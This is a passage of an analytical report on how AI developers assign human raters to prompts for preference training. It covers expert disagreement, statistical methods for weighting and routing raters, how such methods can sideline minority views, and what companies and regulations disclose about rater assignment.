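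More complete prompts should therefore reduce disagreement, but perhaps not by much, because the tags explained only about 3% of it. The HealthBench graders were also applying existing criteria, and they might have disagreed far more about what the criteria should be.

The psychiatrists described different professional norms when Jafari and colleagues interviewed them. The first always began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. The second thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and didn't try again. Both concerns are respectable in psychiatry, and no further fact about the illness would settle which should take priority. A hospital or professional body could settle it for its own members by adopting a guideline.

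The first and third psychiatrists disagreed about what a chatbot should tell its users. One scale measured how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI system. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. The first required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies to which the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave 163 a 2. Averaging those scores would give a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right. Clinical training doesn't obviously equip either of them to settle this disagreement, and who has the standing to settle it is a separate question.

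A developer could partly separate these causes by asking dissenting experts what would change their minds. If the answer is a blood test or the user's age, the prompt needs more information. If it is a ruling from their professional body, the developer has to choose between schools of practice. An expert who would still object with both the information and the ruling probably disagrees about what the user is owed, and sending the prompt to a more senior expert won't help.

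### What a topic label decides

Before an expert sees a prompt, a person or software has to decide what kind of expert it needs. Suppose a user writes, "My employer says I have to get a flu shot. Can I refuse?"

If the developer classes this as a medical prompt, it goes to physicians, who will probably look for an accurate account of the vaccine's benefits and risks. They may mark down an answer that makes the user less likely to get vaccinated. If the developer classes it as legal, it goes to employment lawyers, who will look for exemptions, local law and the risk of dismissal, and may consider encouragement to get vaccinated irrelevant. If the developer classes it as political, it may fall under a guideline that requires balance between supporters and opponents of mandates, and raters who follow it could penalize the answer the physicians liked best.

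Each of these panels could be unanimous. The developer would then see excellent agreement whichever label it used, and could not tell from the agreement figures that the label had decided the outcome. Detecting this would require overlap between the panels.

In published pipelines, a prompt's category often determines both who judges the responses and which criteria they use. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics prompts and work experience in software engineering to judge code. Those who judged code also had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style. Annotators could therefore judge an explanation of a sorting algorithm by different criteria depending on whether the prompt was classified as mathematics or code.

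The first decision about whether a prompt is controversial may be made by an AI model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a language model tagged each preference pair with a task category and with how objective and how controversial the choice was. It also drafted a guideline for judging each pair. Human annotators checked and edited these tags in the data they verified, and followed a protocol with separate guidance for each category and level of controversy.

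### One prompt, three possible judges

Suppose a user writes, "I've taken sertraline for two years and feel fine. How do I stop?" Sertraline is an antidepressant, and stopping it suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms such as dizziness and anxiety. One draft answer explains how doctors usually reduce the dose, lists warning signs and suggests involving the prescriber. The other gives no schedule and tells the user to see a doctor before changing anything.

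A doctor can judge whether the schedule is safe and whether the list of warning signs is complete, and will notice what the user has left out, such as the dose, earlier relapses and other medicines. But a doctor who prefers the second draft may be applying a norm from the clinic, where the prescriber supervises the change and is responsible for the result.

Someone who has stopped taking an antidepressant can judge whether the description of withdrawal matches their experience, and has some idea how readers would act on each draft. A patient who once waited three months for an appointment may think the second draft will lead people to stop on their own, without guidance. This is relevant evidence about safety that the doctor may not have, but it comes from one person's experience, and withdrawal varies a great deal.

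A generalist can judge whether each draft answers the question, is clear, and follows the developer's written policy, but not whether the schedule is too fast.

The doctor knows more about the risks of giving the schedule, and the patient knows more about the risks of withholding it. Neither kind of knowledge settles whether an adult who asks for the schedule is entitled to it without a doctor's agreement.

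Developers can have experts and laypeople judge different qualities. In the evaluation of *Doctor-R1* (2025), a medical chatbot, five people without medical training compared conversations for qualities such as clarity and empathy, because the researchers wanted a typical patient's view. Two licensed physicians scored clinical competence. A layperson imagining an illness is only a rough substitute for a patient, but this arrangement at least doesn't rely on doctors to judge tone. Splitting a judgment into parts can also improve agreement. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal reviewers' agreement on correctness improved by 11% when they judged an answer point by point instead of giving it one overall score.

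Someone must still combine the scores. The second sertraline draft may win if the doctor's rating counts twice as much as the patient's, while the first may win if the two count equally. Choosing the weights is a value judgment, even when every individual score is sound.

### Why a panel may still be easier to justify

A developer could accept all of this and still reasonably prefer an expert panel to an anonymous crowd, because outsiders can ask what the panel's members know, who chose them and what instructions they followed. If the instructions are public, outsiders can also object to them.

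Bentley and colleagues tested a rubric whose developers released the code, invited public comment, and used responses from researchers, clinicians, AI companies and people with experience of mental illness. Under the rubric, a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed about almost exactly this point. The Spring Health clinicians did not have to settle it themselves, which may be one reason they agreed so well. Their agreement shows that they applied the rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. Because the rule is public, anyone who thinks it is wrong can challenge it.

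Most of this advantage comes from publishing the instructions, which a developer could also do for a crowd. Experts add factual accuracy, and perhaps the accountability that comes with a license.

Panels also tend to be small, and their judgments can affect many more items than they rate. For *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of clinical decisions, six experts scored 500 questions, and a model trained on their scores rated another 15,500. Adding members makes a panel's average more stable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), where experts rated simulated counseling, the reliability of one expert's score was between 0.03 and 0.26. For the average of 15 experts, it was 0.79 to 0.84 on four of the five measures and 0.30 on the other. A stable average can still hide a lasting split between two schools of practice. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking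 experts to state their clinical approach before they start, so that a developer can see which approach each rating reflects.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a much larger panel, a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the company's work on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They wrote ideal answers, analyzed and rated the model's replies, or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o.

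The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many of the replies were undesirable. If half were, chance would produce 50% agreement, but if a fifth were, it would produce 68%. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers also made no correction for chance in 2022, when they reported how often the InstructGPT contractors agreed.

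OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, starting with self-harm and harm to others. If missing context is a major cause of disagreement among clinicians, as it seems to be in HealthBench, such summaries may help identify good answers more than a larger panel would.

The clinicians worked from existing guidance. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe ideal and undesired behavior in sensitive conversations, and it asks outside experts to review its definitions and policies. The 2025 post does not include the taxonomies or an explanation of who decided when clinicians disagreed, so outsiders can tell that OpenAI consulted many qualified people but not whose view of a good answer prevailed.

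## What do automatic assignment methods assume about disagreement?

OpenAI could recruit its clinicians one by one, but a vendor with tens of thousands of raters needs software to match people to prompts. The software needs a measure of how good each rater is, but most prompts have no answer key to check ratings against. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Their methods work well when a right answer exists but nobody has written it down. Most of the newer methods for training AI models still assume one exists.

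### Scoring raters without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true facts. The method needs several observers' answers about the same patients, with a record of who gave each answer. It estimates three quantities, defined in *data coding models*, a documentation page for the statistical software Stan: each patient's true category, how common each category is, and each observer's chance of giving each answer, given the true category.

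The true categories would reveal the error rates, and the error rates would help reveal the true categories. The method therefore alternates between them.

1. Start with a guess at every true answer, such as the majority's.
2. Compare each observer with these guesses to estimate that observer's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to observers who make fewer errors.
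4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest case, with two possible answers, the best weight for a rater's vote is the log-odds that the rater is right, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets zero.

Dawid and Skene called their procedure "slow but sure" and reported only preliminary experience with it. Later researchers used it widely, although its results can depend heavily on the starting guess.

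The method can also correct for one-sided errors. If an observer labels as "unsafe" 40% of the conversations that the method has classed as safe, the method will give that observer's "unsafe" labels less weight. This makes sense if the observer is careless but is questionable if the observer has a stricter standard. If a developer pooled the DICES safety expert's labels with those of the more lenient crowd, the method would probably estimate a high false-alarm rate for the expert.

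### Assigning tasks to strangers

Dawid and Skene took the assignments as given. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) asked how a requester on a platform like MTurk should make them in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. The requester has a set of yes-or-no tasks and knows how many workers it can afford per task and the most tasks one worker will accept. Before any workers arrive, the method randomly assigns the tasks to batches of equal size, with each task in the same number of batches. Each arriving worker takes one batch.

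The method then infers the answers much as Dawid and Skene's does. It weights each worker's answers by the worker's reliability, which it estimates from how well their answers on other tasks match the current best guesses. It outputs one answer per task.

Karger and colleagues proved that the error rate falls exponentially as the number of workers per task grows. How fast it falls depends on the crowd's quality, q, which is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is a worker's chance of being right. If 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess, q is 0.3. In a simulation with 1,000 tasks and that value of q, errors fell as predicted.

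The method beats a simple majority vote only if there is enough data to tell good workers from bad ones, which requires (workers per task − 1) × (tasks per worker − 1) × q² to exceed 1. With q at 0.3, five workers per task and five tasks per worker are enough (1.44), but four of each are too few (0.81).

Karger and colleagues also showed that choosing each assignment based on earlier answers would bring little further benefit. But this result assumes that each worker is new and never returns. A vendor that can rehire the same workers has more to gain from tracking them and matching them to tasks. Assigning tasks at random also helps a developer who is concerned about values, because different kinds of workers end up doing the same kinds of tasks.

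Karger and colleagues' examples include deciding which images are suitable for children. They call such questions "highly subjective," yet their model treats every image as having a correct answer. They suggest that a requester can define the correct answer as the one most of the crowd gives. That is reasonable if the requester wants to learn the majority's opinion cheaply, but it makes anyone who disagrees with the majority wrong by definition.

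### Choosing the most reliable teacher

Researchers who study reward learning often call raters "teachers." Their usual model adds one number, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(a) − r(b)))

A teacher with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. Each teacher has a separate β, which the literature calls "rationality," but all teachers share the same reward function r. Teachers can therefore differ in how reliably they pick the higher-reward answer, but not in what they find rewarding.

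*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets a teacher's reliability, β, vary with the question, so the same teacher can be good at one part of a task and poor at another. Its rule sends each comparison to the teacher with the highest β for that comparison. The result is a reward model, which is then used to train an agent.

They tested this with four simulated teachers on two simulated control tasks. With randomly chosen teachers, the agent's average final score was 396 at balancing a pole on a cart and 259 at walking. With the most reliable teacher answering each question, the scores were 756 and 890. The walking result is more convincing because scores on the pole task varied greatly across the five runs.

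The researchers gave their algorithm every teacher's true β, which they acknowledge would be impossible with real people. They define expertise as judging reliably by one's own "underlying preferences," which allows teachers to want different things. But their formula and simulated teachers all use the same reward.

### Active Teacher Selection

Freedman and colleagues built Active Teacher Selection to decide when to ask for another opinion and which teacher to ask, since the most reliable teacher may also be the most expensive. They call the problem a "hidden utility bandit," after the slot machines that mathematicians use to study choices under uncertainty. The system has a set of items whose value it can't see, several "arms" that each produce items at random, and several teachers, each with a reliability parameter β and a price. At each step, it either pulls an arm, which earns the hidden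 value of the item produced, or pays a teacher to compare two items.

The system continually estimates how probable each possible set of values is. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight. It produces a series of decisions and an estimate of each item's worth.

In the main test, the system recommended conferences to an imaginary student and could ask three simulated professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. One professor guessed, one did barely better, and the third was almost always right. Over 20 versions of the problem, Active Teacher Selection earned more reward and estimated the papers' relevance more accurately than methods that gathered opinions for a fixed period and then stopped. A variant that could choose when to ask but not whom usually failed to find the best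 conference.

Asking a less reliable professor sometimes helped the system. A professor with a β of 50 picks the better kind of paper nearly every time, whether it is slightly or much better. A professor with a β of 0.5 picks it 82% of the time when the difference in value is 3 and 97% of the time when it is 7, so how often this professor errs shows how large the difference is.

In a second test, on a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a symptom survey and two kinds of COVID-19 test. The model suits this case well because medical tests differ in accuracy and cost but have no values to disagree about. Freedman and colleagues explicitly limit their work to teachers who "share an underlying utility function" and say that deciding how to combine different values is beyond its scope.

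### Choosing the prompt and the rater together

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) presents a method that chooses the question and the rater at the same time. Its inputs are a set of prompts, each with two answers and a topic category; a list of raters, each with a separate β for each category; and a budget of judgments. It outputs the weights of a reward model and a policy that chooses answers cautiously when those weights are uncertain.

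The method keeps a table of numbers, the information matrix H, that records how precisely the judgments so far pin down each weight. A larger determinant of this matrix means a smaller region in which the true weights probably lie. Statisticians call a plan that maximizes the determinant "D-optimal." At each step the method picks the prompt and rater that would increase it most, which amounts to finding the highest value of

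β² × P(1 − P) × zᵀH⁻¹z

where P is the predicted chance that this rater prefers the second answer and z is the difference between the two answers' features. The first term favours reliable raters, the second favours choices that are hard to predict, and the third favours comparisons unlike those already collected. The method then collects the judgment, updates the weights and repeats.

The first two terms can conflict. If the answers' rewards differ by 2, a rater with a β of 1 scores 0.105 on the first two terms together, while a rater with a β of 2 scores 0.071 because the second rater's choice is almost certain in advance. If the rewards differ by 0.5, the more reliable rater, with a β of 2, scores 0.79 and the other scores 0.24. Liu and colleagues prove in general that the most reliable rater isn't always the most informative.

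They take this to mean that developers shouldn't send legal questions only to lawyers, since people from other fields can add valuable insights. That may be good advice, but the theorem doesn't support it in the way it seems to. The model assumes that laypeople and lawyers want the same thing, and a layperson is useful in it only because mistakes show how far apart two answers are.

In a simulation with 20 raters and 1,000 judgments, the error in the estimated weights was 3.30 when the method chose neither prompts nor raters, 2.16 when it chose only raters, 1.48 when it chose only prompts, and 1.25 when it chose both. Most of the benefit came from choosing prompts.

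Liu and colleagues also tested the method on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with raters sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. They used each trained reward model to pick the best of two to four answers. The scores people had originally given the chosen answers averaged 69.7 out of 100 with their method and 68.7 with random selection. When the method chose judgments in larger batches, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. These gains are statistically significant but small.

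PRISM is an awkward dataset for this test because Liu and colleagues, in their later survey, call its variation between users "a scientific signal rather than a nuisance." In the experiment, however, they estimated each group's β assuming that all 14 groups shared one reward. A group with unusual tastes on a topic would tend to get a low β for that topic. An average score also can't show whether such a group ended up with worse answers.

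### A careful minority that looks unreliable

To see what can go wrong, suppose a pool has 70 raters from a majority and 30 from a minority. The two groups want the same answer on 80% of items and opposite answers on the other 20%. All the raters are equally careful, and each picks the answer their own group wants 90% of the time.

The developer scores each rater against the majority's label. Majority raters agree with it on 90% of items. Minority raters agree with it on 90% of the uncontested items, which make up 80% of the total, but on only 10% of the contested ones, so they score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. With many judgments per item, a method that infers the correct labels from agreement among raters would produce roughly the same scores without using the majority's labels as input.

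The log-odds weights are 2.20 for a majority rater and 1.05 for a minority rater, so a minority rater has less than half as much influence. If two minority raters and one majority rater each give their own group's answer on a contested item, the majority rater's answer wins by 2.20 to 2.09. A cutoff of 75%, which OpenAI used as a soft threshold for InstructGPT, removes the whole minority once each rater has judged enough items for chance errors to average out. In a 20-item test, about 42% of the minority would fall below the cutoff, compared with 1% of the majority.

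| How the developer treats the scores | Minority's share of influence | Rate for the majority's answer on contested items | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Uses log-odds weights | 17% | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Applies a 75% cutoff | 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The majority's answer wins in every row, but the reward gap more than triples, so training would push the model much harder towards that answer. The raters' average agreement with the label rises from 85% to 90% after the cutoff, so it would seem to the developer that the filter had improved the data.

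Measuring reliability by topic, as the dual method does, can further reduce minority raters' influence where they disagree. Suppose all the contested items concern one topic. Minority raters then score 90% on the other topics and get full weight there, but they score only 10% on the contested topic. Their log-odds weight on that topic is −2.20, so their votes would count as evidence for the answer they rejected. The dual method doesn't allow a negative β, so it would give them a β close to zero on that topic and stop asking them about it. Performance-based assignment like that in the Cheems project carries the same risk.

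Freedman and colleagues warn that β might be linked to education, seniority or cultural background, and that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely. They recommend auditing the estimates and setting fairness constraints on who gets asked. The example suggests that even an accurate estimate can mislead, because the 74% correctly measures agreement but is mistakenly read as a measure of care.

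The minority in the example is unusually uniform. The studies of demographic traits suggest that much real disagreement doesn't follow group lines. If so, a filter would remove scattered individuals rather than a group. Careless raters are also common on open platforms, and a developer has to remove them. One way is to ask people the same question twice, some time apart. In the example, raters from both groups would repeat their answer 82% of the time, while someone who guessed would do so 50% of the time. Another way is to score raters only on items with a checkable answer, where both groups are right 90% of the time.

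### Methods that keep different values apart

Other methods don't assume a shared reward. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model learns to predict each rater's judgment of a text from the text itself and the rater's identity and demographic groups. The developer then chooses the members of an imaginary jury, and their predicted judgments determine the verdict. On a contested item in the example, a jury with eight majority and four minority members would give the majority's answer 7.6 of 12 votes on average, while a jury of six and six would be tied.

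The developer still has to choose the groups and the number of seats for each. The verdict also depends on how well the model predicts individual raters. When Xu and colleagues compared jury learning with several other models on these predictions, it often came second but did much worse on their large dataset of toxic comments.

A group-weighted objective brings a similar choice into training. The developer measures how badly the reward model fits each group's judgments, multiplies each result by a weight and minimizes the total. In the example, the majority's answer keeps its rate of 0.66 on contested items if the weights are proportional to headcount, and gets 0.50 if the two groups have equal weights. A developer could also train for whichever group the model fits worst, which also gives 0.50, however small the minority is. This protects small groups, but it makes deciding who counts as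 a group extremely important. The reward model would still rank answers by Borda count, but the groups would have different shares of the vote.

Seats and weights play the same role as the share q in the earlier formula for mixing two groups of raters. Hiring and routing usually set that share as a side effect, but these methods require someone to specify it. Better statistics can't settle what to estimate, which Liu and colleagues call the central challenge in their survey. The target could be an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's, or a robust compromise.

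Mixture-of-experts reward models seem to offer a way to handle disagreement among annotators. The "experts" are parts of a neural network, and a small component called a router sets how much each part contributes. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind on crowdworkers' comparisons of simulated robot movements. Robots trained with a four-expert model averaged 84.3 on a set of movement tasks, compared with 77.4 for those trained with a similar one-expert model. The advantage was negligible with ten annotators and grew as the number rose to 100, which suggests that the extra experts help with disagreement and don't just make the model larger.

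The router in PrefMoE receives only the robot's movements, not the identity of the rater, so the model gives each movement a single score regardless of who is judging. If half the raters prefer one movement and half prefer the other, the model still learns only one reward gap between them. The experts may help it apply different standards to different kinds of movement, but they can't represent two opposing views of the same movement. Yuan and colleagues also had to choose the number of experts and add a penalty for using them unevenly, because one expert soon dominated without it.

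Xu and colleagues' model of annotator disagreement uses the rater's identity and demographics to choose among its experts, so it can predict different ratings of the same text from different raters. However, it isn't a reward model. A developer who wanted to train a chatbot with it would have to decide whose predicted rating to use as the reward, which again means choosing a jury.

### What is known about use in production

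There is little public evidence that AI developers use any of these methods to assign prompts. Freedman and colleagues write that standard RLHF systems don't choose which teacher to ask, and that most deployed systems collect a fixed batch of judgments before training. But they base this on published research, which may not reflect what companies do privately.

Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, offers a ready-made version of Dawid and Skene's method, described on the documentation page *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*. The page doesn't show that any developer has used it on preference data. The tests of Active Teacher Selection and the expertise rule were simulations, and the dual method's test on PRISM reused existing human judgments, so none of them shows how a live system would treat raters who disagree.

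## What do AI developers disclose, and what must they disclose?

Outsiders can't tell how a company assigns prompts to raters unless the company, or someone who works for it, describes the process. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic explained how they had picked their raters, and the Cheems researchers later published each step of their assignment process. But the technical documents for most commercial models since 2023 contain very little about who judged which prompts, and neither European nor Californian law expressly requires developers to publish this information.

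### Ten questions about six model families

Chalkidis surveyed the public papers, technical reports and system cards for six families of models. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, mostly about its abilities, its risks and the tests it has undergone.) The documents date from March 2022 to August 2025. Chalkidis tried to answer ten questions about each family:

1. What objectives should the model follow?
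2. Who chose those objectives?
3. Which objective takes priority when two conflict?
4. What form does the annotation take, such as comparing answers or editing them?
5. How does the developer hire, select and prepare annotators?
6. How does it select the prompts?
7. Does it filter the preference data?
8. How much preference data does it collect?
9. How does it use the data in training?
10. Does it publish the data?

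The list covers how developers select annotators and prompts, but not how they decide which annotator judges which prompt. Most of the documents barely describe either selection, so few could have provided that information anyway. Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama received high grades.

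| Model family | Fullest account of the raters | What later documents add about them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 2022: number of contractors, screening test, demographics, full guidelines | Nothing |
| Anthropic's Claude | 2022: recruitment, demographics, excerpts from the guidelines | Outside platforms recruit and manage the workers |
| Meta's Llama | 2023: tests for candidates, but no numbers or demographics | Vendors supply human-generated data |
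| Google's Gemini | 2023: attention to diversity in "certain" projects | Nothing |
| Google's Gemma | 2024: a mention of "human raters" | Nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 2024: a mention of annotators who rank answers | Nothing |

Meta described in detail how it tested the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but Chalkidis could not establish whether the people who made its roughly 1.4 million comparisons had taken the same tests. Candidates took tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, answered questions on sensitive topics, graded sample answers and wrote answers of their own. Meta checked how well they matched its guidelines on quality and on sensitive topics, so its test, like OpenAI's, favoured people who already shared the company's view of what is sensitive.

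Google's first Gemini report has a similar gap. It says that Google considered gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for certain data projects, but doesn't say whether any of those projects collected preferences.

For Claude 3, Anthropic wrote that several data work platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects. Vendors therefore handle recruitment and day-to-day management. Anthropic doesn't specify in that statement who writes the qualification tests, or whether it tells the platforms which workers should see which prompts.

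Chalkidis does not rule out secrecy as a cause of the decline but thinks three others matter more. Developers now write mainly about new abilities, such as reasoning and working with images. Their methods of collecting human feedback may not have changed enough to be worth describing again. Developers have also replaced much of the human data with AI-generated data.

The second explanation is hard to accept for the choice of raters, which has changed a great deal since 2022 as vendors have begun recruiting professionals by the hour. The third explanation would be stronger if developers had stopped using raters, but Anthropic's May 2025 statement for Claude 4 still described workers who choose between model outputs.

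The survey is one researcher's working paper, and it may have missed some relevant details because, as Chalkidis notes, they sometimes appear in the appendices of 100-page documents. It leaves out DeepSeek and Kimi, two leading Chinese families of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and it ends before the models of 2026. It also covers technical documents but not blog posts. In an October 2025 post about its network of nearly 300 clinicians, OpenAI disclosed more about who had judged one kind of conversation than it had about any raters in the surveyed GPT documents since 2022.

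Admission is the best-documented kind of routing decision, thanks to the papers from 2022 and 2023. Much of the public evidence on tiers comes from vendors' job advertisements. OpenAI published its skip instruction in 2022, but the public learned of Google's stricter rule through a reporter who saw internal guidance. Chalkidis reports no rule from any of the six families for matching prompts to raters by subject (assignment) or for passing a disagreement to someone more senior (escalation). These are therefore the least documented routing decisions, and they are also where a developer is most likely to separate contested prompts from the rest.

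### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

That fall overstates how much more secretive companies became, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the project, 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%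 the year before. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

Three of the 100 indicators are about the people who create or judge training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which sets out one company's score on each indicator, gives the definitions:

- The developer names its five largest sources of new human-generated data. A source can be a whole vendor or an in-house team.
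- The developer discloses the instructions it gives to each of these sources.
- The developer discloses how much the workers earn, which countries at least a quarter of them live in, and what protections they have. It also gets the point if it discloses that it doesn't know.

Anthropic scored zero on all three. It said that it gets human-generated data from internal teams and various vendors, and that further details are proprietary. It had published detailed standards for workers' wellbeing, but not their pay. The researchers knew about the instructions in Anthropic's 2022 paper but gave no credit for them, because nobody outside the company could tell whether it still used them. The same doubt applies to most of what is publicly known about how developers choose raters, because the best evidence is about models that the companies replaced years ago.

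These three indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data. IBM satisfied all 12, and AI21 Labs satisfied 11. Google and Meta each satisfied four, Anthropic three, Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek two each, and OpenAI one. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI satisfied none. Most of the 12 are about web pages, licensed material, users' conversations and synthetic data, so these scores are only a rough guide to openness about raters. But OpenAI, which published the fullest account in 2022, satisfied only one of the 12 in 2025, and so at most one of the three on human data.

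Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that openness is largely a company's own choice, since nothing in the industry prevents a high score. IBM's result supports this, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses and may face different pressures than makers of popular chatbots do.

Companies can also raise their scores while revealing little about raters. Disclosure about human labor was one of the main areas of improvement between 2023 and 2024, but partly because several companies stated that they used no such labor. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) still listed data labor among the areas where most developers were opaque.

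A company could satisfy all three indicators without disclosing its routing. The index's example of a good answer lists an in-house team in the United States and a vendor with workers in Kenya, along with their pay and protections. It doesn't show which team judged which kinds of question, such as medical or political ones. The indicator on instructions comes closest to covering routing. A full disclosure of a developer's instructions would include a rule telling its vendor to send medical prompts to doctors, but not a rule the vendor made for itself.

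### Documentation standards for datasets

Researchers have designed several templates for describing a dataset, any of which a developer could use for preference data.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, includes a question on who took part in collecting the data, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and how much they were paid. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) goes further, calling for the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. It also calls for the demographics of the people who wrote the annotation guidelines, which is sensible because a guideline can settle a contested case before any annotator sees it.

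*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to covering routing. It prompts dataset makers to consider whether some perspectives should count more than others and, if so, how they sought out people who hold them. It also includes questions about patterns of disagreement and how annotators' individual answers relate to the final labels. A developer who answered all of these carefully would probably mention that specialists judged some items, but no question directly covers how each item reached its annotator.

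The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, publishes guidance on buying data work. It is mostly about treating workers well, through fair pay, pilot projects, clear instructions and ways to raise problems. It also advises companies to find workers suited to the task, but doesn't require them to record how they matched workers to tasks. Google's first Gemini report said that its data collection met best practices based on this guidance, but contained nothing about which raters judged which prompts.

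A description of the whole rater pool doesn't show which raters judged which prompts. Suppose a developer states in a datasheet that 50 physicians and 50 generalists judged 10,000 prompts, of which 2,000 were medical. The physicians may have judged all the medical prompts, or the developer may have assigned everything at random. Physicians would supply all the medical judgments used to train the reward model in the first case, but only about half in the second. The datasheet would be accurate either way. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would need a table showing how many prompts of each kind went to each group, which would add only a few lines.

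Researchers don't reliably report even the simpler facts. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), R. Stuart Geiger and colleagues checked whether papers that used machine learning to classify tweets reported who had labeled the data, what qualifications and training the labelers had, and whether several people had labeled the same items. The papers differed widely. The sample came from one narrow field, before chatbots were common, so it is only indirect evidence about preference data.

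Published preference datasets have similar gaps. Jha examined four datasets, looking for ones in which two different pools of raters had judged the same items, but only two were usable. The version of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined had scores that its makers had already combined, with no record of who gave them. PRISM records its participants in unusual detail, but each conversation had only one participant, so no two people judged the same item.

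Documentation can also be wrong. MultiPref's documentation stated as a key assumption that annotators within a group did not vary. Jha could show this to be false only because the dataset included each annotator's labels.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. California has a law on training data, AB 2013. None of these rules mentions rater assignment by name.

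| Legal duty | Does it cover rater assignment? | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU: public summary of training content | No | Anyone |
| EU: technical documentation, using the model documentation form | Arguably, as part of annotation methods | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU: information for companies that build on the model | No | Those companies |
| EU: data rules for high-risk systems | Arguably, as part of labeling procedures | Regulators |
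| California: AB 2013 | No | Anyone |

No public disclosure requirement covers rater routing. Only regulators see what developers disclose under the requirements that might cover it.

#### The public summary

Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission provides the template. According to the accompanying notice, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, and this purpose explains much of what the template covers. A novelist can use the summary to find out whether a company crawled the web, but the template wasn't designed to show whose judgments shaped a chatbot's manner.

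OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), last updated on July 30, 2026, names the company's web crawler, GPTBot, and one large public dataset, Common Crawl. It also lists the AI models that generated synthetic data, including GPT-5 and the GPT-4 family, because the template has a field for them. The template has no equivalent field for people, and OpenAI describes their work in two sentences under "Other sources of data." OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data to improve the models on many tasks, and that "experienced professionals" helped create data about real-world knowledge work.

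This confirms that OpenAI still uses people and vendors, which its technical documents had left unclear. It doesn't identify the professions, give the number of people involved, or specify whether they wrote answers, compared them or both. OpenAI also says that its disclosures about the types and quantities of training data apply to later releases of the same model. OpenAI could therefore presumably change vendors, or move a subject from generalists to specialists, without having to update the summary.

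#### The model documentation form

Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation. The European Commission says they can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has done. The code comes with the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*.

The most relevant row covers how the developer obtained and selected its data, "including methods and resources used to annotate data." Read broadly, this includes who the annotators were and how items reached them, but a developer who read it narrowly could write only that contractors compared pairs of answers on a vendor's platform. The recommended length is 300 words, which must also cover synthetic data and any rights to third-party data. A developer could describe a process like the one in Cheems in half that length, but the form gives it no particular reason to do so.

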